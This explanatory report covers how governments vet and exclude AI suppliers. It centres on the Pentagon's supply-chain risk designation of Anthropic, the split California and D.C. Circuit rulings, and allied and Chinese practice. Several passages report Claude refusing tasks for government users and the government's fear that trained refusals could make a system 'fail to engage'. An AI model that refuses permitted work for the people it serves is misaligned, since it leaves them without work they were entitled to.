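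The Department of Defense already has one rule that applies regardless of what a model intends. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified. They must review it at least about as strictly as human-written code, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. The instruction governs the department's own software, so an AI company that uses one model to write the training code for the next can set its own rules.

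## When may a government exclude an AI supplier as a supply-chain risk?

A government that doesn't trust an AI supplier can stop buying from it and make its contractors do the same. American law lets officials exclude products because of the country they come from, or exclude a named supplier after finding that it poses a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 the Department of Defense used the second power against Anthropic, an American company that it had granted a Top Secret facility clearance. Two federal courts then reached opposite results.

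### Exclusion by country of origin

Section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 bans military use of DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials don't need evidence that a particular model is dangerous. A rule like this is quick to apply, and a supplier cannot escape it by promising to behave well, but it also excludes harmless products.

The act's waivers matter because analysts can hardly study rival models without running them. In the White House memorandum of June 2026, President Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise analysing foreign AI that threatens the United States.

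The origin of a chatbot that DeepSeek runs on its own servers is easy to establish, but the origin of a model whose weights anyone can download is much harder to establish. Suppose an American start-up downloads a Chinese model, trains it further on maintenance manuals, renames it and sells it to a defence contractor, which builds it into a tool for ordering spare parts. The seller and the servers are American, but most of what the model learned comes from its training in China. The ban would be nearly useless if suppliers could avoid it by renaming a model. But the more the start-up retrains the model, the less clear it becomes whether the model should still count as Chinese.

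Distillation makes it even harder to say whether a product is Chinese. If the start-up had trained an American model on a Chinese model's answers, the product would contain no Chinese weights but might have picked up some of the Chinese model's behaviour. A tester who has both sets of weights can compare them for signs of copying, but a buyer who can use the product only through a web service has to rely on what the seller discloses. The department's new rule that its software teams record which AI models they use will help only if sellers know and disclose what they started from.

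### Two powers to exclude a named supplier

The Secretary of Defense can exclude a particular supplier under either of two statutes. Neither requires the supplier to have foreign shareholders, which the ownership review covers.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2011 | In the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
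| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a covered product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent national security interest if the usual notice is to be cut short |
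| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance, though the Constitution may | Notice and a chance to respond first, except in urgent cases |
| Court review | An ordinary lawsuit in a federal district court | A petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Congress wrote the older power, section 3252, because it feared that a global technology industry gave attackers a way into military systems. In its 2012 instructions, the department described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Before using the power, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The power covers only national security systems,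 so the Secretary cannot use it to keep a company out of other agencies.

A company excluded under section 4713 has 60 days from the notice to petition the court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

### The quarrel over two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The August ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department raised no security objection to these limits at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

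That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

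On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement two days later.

On 27 February Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth said that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and that no business working with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice under both statutes on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very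 close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It had to bring one case in California and another in Washington because the two statutes have different routes for review. The export-control letter Anthropic received from the Commerce Department in June was a separate matter.

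### The best case for each side

The department's case begins with a commander's need to know that a model will follow instructions during an operation. The supplier decides in training which tasks the model will refuse, and nobody can read those decisions directly from the weights. Anthropic had strong views about how the military should use Claude. According to Michael, its leaders suggested in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. If Anthropic trained a new refusal into the next version, soldiers might discover it in combat, when a lawsuit for breach of contract wouldn't help them.

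Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he similarly argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. The department also said that it could not solve the problem just by declining to buy Claude, because other contractors could still build Claude into what they sell to the department.

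Anthropic answers that saboteurs hide what they are doing, whereas it had stated its two limits in its contracts and in public. The department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges in May that officials could buy from someone else if the limits were unacceptable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Dunbar said the government normally keeps this label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. Officials' behaviour also helped Anthropic's case. They had continued negotiating after the designation, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos.

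During the litigation, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war. Michael had made the claim in his memo and repeated it in a sworn declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. Anthropic had given evidence that it cannot reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government offered no rebuttal. The government later told the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It abandoned the claim in the Washington case too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

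### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts by an adversary. Openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act, and she found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product.

Lin also found that the department had ignored the safeguards in the statute and in its own regulations. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. Hegseth declared that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and he did not discuss any in his letters to Congress.

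The judge also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge found that the government had also violated due process, because no emergency justified acting before Anthropic could see the allegations and reply. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with the company.

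Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also leaves the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under section 4713. The judges called the questions "novel and difficult" in their order, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The section 4713 designation therefore stayed in force while Lin's order blocked the other.

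On 25 September the court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation, within the meaning of the statute, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

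The majority pointed to occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. Two points weaken this evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems, and the one refusal described in the California ruling involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

Anthropic's other arguments also failed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. The judges doubted that the label had done much harm, since the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. The department had not followed the advance procedures in section 4713, but the majority considered this harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed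 the decision. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that places lawful limits on its product must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

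Anthropic asked on 13 October for the panel or the full court to rehear the case. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open in November.

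### How one record produced two results

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference between the rulings. One statute concerns an adversary subverting a system, and a supplier that openly limits how customers use its product is hard to describe that way. The other covers a person who affects how a system operates. The supplier is certainly a person, and training a model does shape how the model operates. The Washington majority made this distinction itself and accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, so both rulings can be right on this point.

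The judges disagreed about free speech because they drew opposite conclusions from the same events, not because of the wording, as the First Amendment is the same in both courts. Michael kept negotiating after Anthropic criticised the department in public. The Washington majority took this as a sign that officials did not mind the criticism and cared only about the contract. Lin thought the government was pursuing a deal in private while making an example of the company in public.

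The scope of the cases may have mattered. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Both were far broader than any supply problem required and used openly hostile language. The Washington court was reviewing a narrower designation, which a contract dispute more plausibly explains.

The government's position is hard to reconcile with the majority's explanation. In California, the government said it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had accepted the department's terms. If she was right, Anthropic's refusal to sign cannot be the whole reason for the designation.

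The courts also disagreed about how much procedure matters. The Washington majority was willing to assume that a proper assessment, or a reply from Anthropic, would not have changed Hegseth's mind, but Lin was not. Lin's approach seems better suited to a technical dispute, because Michael's memo rested on a mistake about access to deployed models that Anthropic could have corrected in a single letter.

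### When a usage limit counts as a risk

If the Washington ruling stands, "supply-chain risk" can describe a supplier working for a foreign intelligence service, or a loyal and secure one that won't let the military use its product for everything the law allows. Vetting staff and owners helps to find the first kind of supplier but not the second, whose limits on use are written in the contract. An outsider who sees only the label can't tell which problem officials found.

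The ruling could also apply well beyond AI. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and that one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

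The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. Those conditions offer limited protection if a court will accept a wish to end the relationship completely as sufficient reason. All the leading AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading, which developer to exclude depends largely on the Secretary's judgement.

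Supporters of the ruling can reply that a targeting system that stops working because of its maker's principles is as useless to the military as one that a spy has disabled. This is a good reason for the department to refuse a product with limits it cannot accept, but a weaker reason to put the supplier in the same legal category as a saboteur, since officials could instead end its contracts and forbid its use in particular systems.

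The broad reading may also make suppliers less candid. The department knew about Anthropic's two limits because the company had written them down and argued for them. A supplier that fears designation has a reason to describe its model's refusals vaguely, and the department would then have to test the model to find out what it refuses to do.

### What the June memorandum adds

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, gives agencies another way to deal with suppliers that want limits on how their AI is used. Section 2(c) requires that vendors not be able to prevent the use of military AI systems, disable them or secretly change them.

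A model that runs on the government's own machines, where its maker can't access it, already meets most of this requirement. According to the evidence in the California case, Claude met most of it before the memorandum existed. It is less clear whether a refusal trained into a model before delivery counts as a capability to "prevent use". The section applies more naturally to a model that the vendor hosts and could switch off.

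Section 3(b) requires the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policies in section 2. This requirement includes subcontracts and applies as far as the law permits. Officials can terminate for default, on the grounds that the company failed to perform, or for convenience, without having to prove fault.

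Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, for example for testing, sharing intelligence on threats, or an urgent operation. They must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

Lawyers and analysts link this section to the Anthropic dispute. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit government use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* gives a similar reading.

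The memorandum does not mention usage limits. The policies in section 2 also forbid ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, so agencies could in theory drop a company for helping with either. A single refusal should not count as a repeated pattern, but the memorandum does not specify how many would. It gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

Ending a contract is still milder than designation. The supplier loses the business but is not officially labeled a security risk, and other contractors can keep using its products unless the agency also acts against their subcontracts. Now that section 3(b) exists, a Secretary who wants to designate another company under either statute may find it harder to argue that less intrusive measures were unavailable.

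### What contractors must do now

Lin's injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, the president's order to all agencies and the ban on commercial dealings. The other ruling leaves the section 4713 designation in force, so the department can still keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

The designation alone does not require a contractor to remove Claude. According to Mondaq, the duty begins when a contracting officer gives specific written direction, for example by adding the order to a solicitation or changing an existing contract. Another article in the National Law Review more cautiously advises defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement already. It makes sense for a company to prepare before it is legally bound, since it needs time to find out where it uses a product.

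Two standard clauses in the procurement rules set out the work:

- Before bidding, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it would supply or use a banned product, and state the result.
- While the contract runs, it must not provide or use a banned product as part of the work unless a waiver applies.
- It must regularly check the government's contractor database, the System for Award Management, for new orders.
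- If it discovers that it has supplied or used a banned product, it must report this.

The ban applies to work under the contract and does not automatically cover the whole company. Suppose an engineering firm has a contract that includes the order. Under that contract, it sells the department a translation tool built on Claude, and its programmers use Claude to write other software. Its marketing staff also use Claude to draft advertisements for civilian customers. The firm must replace Claude in the translation tool and in its programmers' work, even though the programmers never deliver Claude itself. It can probably keep using Claude for marketing if it can show that this work is separate.

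Shared systems are harder to classify. If the firm's personnel software runs on Claude and assigns staff to both military and civilian projects, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the software is part of the contract work. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid such questions. If many do, the designation will have an effect closer to that of the general boycott that Lin struck down.

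Subcontractors add to the uncertainty, because a company may not know which model runs inside the software it buys. Many defence contractors have already received requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and the wording of these requests varies. A firm that certifies this for its whole business, when the clause covers only one contract, risks being wrong about a tool it has never examined.

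## How do governments vet AI companies based in another country?

American officials treat foreign ownership as a problem that a company can usually fix. Most other governments would lose access to the best AI products if they insisted on the same fixes. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American group. Britain and its allies therefore concentrate on what they can inspect, mainly the vendor's local office, the staff who see secrets, and the machines that run the model.

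### Britain clears a site and the people in it

A company needs a British facility security clearance if it will keep material classified SECRET or above on its own premises. The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) explains that each clearance covers one site, so a large supplier may need several. As in the United States, a company cannot apply for itself. It needs a sponsor, which can be a British department, a cleared supplier that wants to subcontract, an international body such as NATO, or a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain.

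The British process is easier for newcomers in that a company without a clearance may bid for classified work, and officials must not favour a rival that already has one. The winner must get its clearance before the ministry awards the contract.

At least half of the company's directors must be British nationals who live in the UK. The ministry may require a British majority if the site will hold a lot of classified material. If the board is evenly split, a British chair must have the casting vote. The director responsible for security and the staff who run it day to day must also be British and pass vetting.

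These conditions can apply to a "UK Management Board" instead of the main board, which makes them workable for a foreign vendor. An American developer could appoint British managers to run its London office without changing who runs the company in California. But the clearance then reveals little about the people in California who train the model.

Outsiders cannot check which AI companies have qualified, because a supplier may tell only British officials and other cleared suppliers that it holds a clearance. The ministry restricts disclosure to avoid drawing attention to sites that hold secrets.

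The British government's *National security vetting* (2024) describes the checks on individuals. The main levels are:

| Level | Access | Main checks | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (BPSS), not a formal clearance | OFFICIAL material | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | Left to the employer |
| Counter Terrorist Check | Sites and information of value to terrorists | Adds a questionnaire, all convictions and Security Service (MI5) records | 10 years |
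| Security Check (SC) | Regular SECRET, occasional supervised TOP SECRET | Adds credit and financial history | 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular TOP SECRET | Adds a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | 7 years |

Enhanced versions of SC and DV exist for a few posts. At the two middle levels, staff of contractors without a facility clearance are reviewed earlier, after five and seven years. Officials can review anyone sooner, but the gaps between scheduled reviews are long compared with the continuous vetting that has replaced most American reinvestigations.

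The guidance does not generally require British citizenship for clearance, whereas American law reserves clearances for citizens. Residence matters more, because investigators need records they can check. Government job advertisements commonly ask for about three years in Britain for a Counter Terrorist Check, five for Security Check (SC) and ten for Developed Vetting (DV), though officials can make exceptions. An Indian researcher who has worked in London for six years might therefore be cleared to SECRET in Britain, but an Indian colleague who has worked in San Francisco for six years could not get an American clearance. Departments can still reserve particular posts for British nationals.

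Britain also screens some researchers who have no clearance. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, requires everyone who does research for it under these rules to submit a form for screening unless they already hold a clearance. This screening resembles the partial checks that some American analysts want for AI laboratories, but it covers work that Dstl pays for, not a vendor's commercial research.

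### Excluding a supplier under British law

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets a public body exclude a bidder if the bidder or a "connected person", such as its parent company, poses a threat to national security. A body outside central government needs a minister's agreement first. Ministers can also investigate a supplier and put it on a public debarment list. If they list it on national security grounds, they describe the contracts the entry covers, and public bodies must exclude the supplier from those. The supplier can appeal to a court.

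The British test does not mention an adversary or sabotage, the words that divided American judges over Anthropic. It gives ministers wide discretion, but they can limit a debarment to some contracts, so they could bar a company from intelligence work and still let it sell software to hospitals.

The Act is better suited to state-owned foreign suppliers than to private companies that must obey their own government. The US government is probably not a "connected person" of OpenAI or Anthropic, although it can order either company to stop serving foreigners. Ministers could argue that being subject to such orders makes the company itself a threat, but that argument would exclude every American developer.

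### Australia and Canada

Australia's Department of Defence runs a membership scheme called the Defence Industry Security Program. A company joins at one of four levels, from entry level up to TOP SECRET, and must meet standards for governance, personnel, premises and cyber security. It must be registered in Australia, but a foreign vendor can join through a local subsidiary. It must also disclose foreign ownership and influence, and appoint security officers who can get an Australian clearance. Clearances normally require Australian citizenship and, at the higher levels, a background that investigators can check going back ten years. Agencies can waive the citizenship rule in exceptional cases.

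Under Canada's Contract Security Program, a company needs an organisation screening for sensitive but unclassified work and a facility clearance for classified work. Both require a sponsor. Canada does not always review a company's foreign ownership, but it does when a contract involves especially sensitive material, such as encryption equipment.

All three countries can clear a foreign company's local branch, but none of their schemes was designed to examine how the parent company trains its models.

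### What the contracts reveal

The public terms of agreements with American companies mostly concern hosting. In September 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a service disconnected from the public internet. The German armed forces' IT company, BWI, chose the same kind of Google system that year and planned to run it in its own data centres. Australia agreed in 2024 to spend at least A$2 billion on a cloud for top-secret data that an Australian subsidiary of Amazon Web Services would build. The announcements gave little detail about how the governments vetted the companies' staff.

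Governments set looser terms for everyday office work. OpenAI began offering to store business customers' data in Britain in October 2025, when the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants. Local storage makes the data easier to protect under British law, but an American company still runs the service and can be ordered to stop providing it. Britain's 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding and set no vetting requirements for staff.

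France puts more weight on who controls the cloud provider. To earn the SecNumCloud certificate, a provider must have its headquarters in the European Union, and investors from outside the Union may hold no more than 24 percent individually or 39 percent together. American technology can still qualify if a French company operates it. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence firm Thales, obtained the certificate in December 2025 for a service built on Google's software. This arrangement protects French data from an order addressed to Google, but S3NS still needs Google's software updates.

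### Where reciprocal clearances stop

Allied governments sign bilateral security agreements under which one government vouches for its own companies and citizens to another, so that they don't repeat each other's checks. The UK Ministry of Defence's Industry Security Assurance Centre handles facility clearances and arranges clearances for international visits.

Suppose an American developer has a Top Secret facility clearance in the United States and wants to do SECRET work for Britain. British officials can ask their American counterparts to confirm the clearance and then send material to the cleared American site. To keep the material in its London office, the developer needs a separate British clearance for that office. A British engineer with Security Check (SC) clearance could visit the American site once British officials had confirmed the engineer's status, but could not see documents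 that the US government restricts to Americans.

A recognised clearance also does not replace an export licence. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, for example, made no exception for foreigners with a clearance from an allied country. Since September 2024, American arms-export rules have let approved British and Australian companies receive much defence technology without individual licences, but the exemption excludes a list of technologies.

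### When the supplier's government says no

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models under voluntary agreements with their developers, often before release. It does not approve purchases, but its tests are Britain's closest equivalent to an independent check of the product itself. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

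Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from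 UK agency*.

The American government wanted time to secure its own systems before partners received the models. That is reasonable when a model is good at finding software flaws, since each extra organisation with early access is another place it could leak from. But allies have systems to secure too, and the wait could be long. According to the Greek news site Enikos, the American testing centre has only a few dozen technical staff and no permanent director.

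The restriction was partial, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access to the most powerful models. There is less evidence for a full reversal of the American policy than the headline of NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* suggests. The one model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, which was not part of the reported request. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions that the unpublished American framework for new models leaves open.

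Britain could not have predicted this interruption from any of its checks on companies, because Anthropic's owners, staff and premises had not changed and the decision came from an allied government.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that Britain run frontier models on local machines to guard against a "foreign kill switch". They also recommend that procurement terms address the risk of losing access. A local copy would keep working after a cut-off, but it would become outdated quickly, and the US government could still forbid delivery of the next version.

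They also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other. Britain already had something similar. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a 2024 agreement between the British and American testing institutes to share access to models. That agreement did not prevent the September request, so a new guarantee would need consequences for breaking it.

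In *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*, the think tank IPPR proposes that middle powers form an alliance to bargain with Washington. It argues that Britain's own strengths, such as chip design, give it little to bargain with, but that other countries have more. The plan depends on those countries refusing separate deals with Washington, even in a crisis, when such deals would be tempting.

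### Buying from domestic developers

It is hard to tell how much of a purchase is domestic. Of £19.2 billion that the British public sector spent with its 150 largest suppliers, 42 percent went to companies with British headquarters. IPPR found that only 15 percent went to companies that also had British owners, employed a largely local workforce and did not resell other firms' products.

The government is trying to raise that share. On 2 December 2026 it announced the first two contracts in a £180 million programme to buy from British AI companies. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, they went to Arondite, which will help the military run AI across its systems, and Doubleword, which aims to make the computing behind AI cheaper. Both will do all their project work in Britain. Neither contract is for training a frontier model, so the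 programme does more to strengthen the software around the model than to replace an American supplier.

France has a stronger domestic option. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris-based AI developer, to give the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. French officials can inspect the company directly, and the US government cannot order Mistral to cut off their access the way it did with Anthropic.

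Mistral still has foreign ties. The Dutch company ASML took a stake of about 11 percent in 2025, American venture funds are also investors, and Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips. Its staff could steal or sabotage a model just as an American company's could, so the ministry needs the same insider controls. Buyers also give up some performance, because the strongest models on the market are American.

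A country other than France that buys from Mistral instead of a US company depends on the French government rather than the US government, unless it chooses one of the models whose weights Mistral lets anyone download. No government can withdraw weights that the customer already has, but the customer must find the staff and computers to run the model, and test it for hidden behaviour without much help from Mistral.

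### China restricts its engineers' travel

China also worries about the same loss, and it responds by controlling whether important people can leave. In 2025 Firstpost reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports to prevent leaks. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this.

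By May 2026, Chinese officials were deciding which staff of private AI firms needed approval to travel, and they chose people for their importance to the country and not just their seniority, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are affected. China later extended the curbs to some executives' families, which makes it harder for those executives to leave for good.

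State Council Order 841, a published regulation in force since 15 September, adds formal penalties. It allows exit bans on citizens who break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* points out that the order sets no time limit for these bans. Someone who endangers national security through illegal activity abroad can be kept in China for six months to three years after returning. Officials need not notify the person if doing so could harm national security or a criminal investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). China's internet regulator replied to critics that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear, but the regulation's broad terms leave officials to decide who is affected.

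Beijing is also tightening control over what companies disclose. In The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), sources describe meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export licences for the weights, source code and training methods of leading models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the proposal would cover any model that used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters (individual weights), or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Companies had to start registering certain exports immediately, before the list was final.

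Travel controls can keep a researcher who knows a company's methods from emigrating. They don't stop someone at home from sending files abroad, and no public evidence shows that they have prevented a leak. They could also worsen the loss of talent. The Straits Times notes that engineers with global ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to stop.
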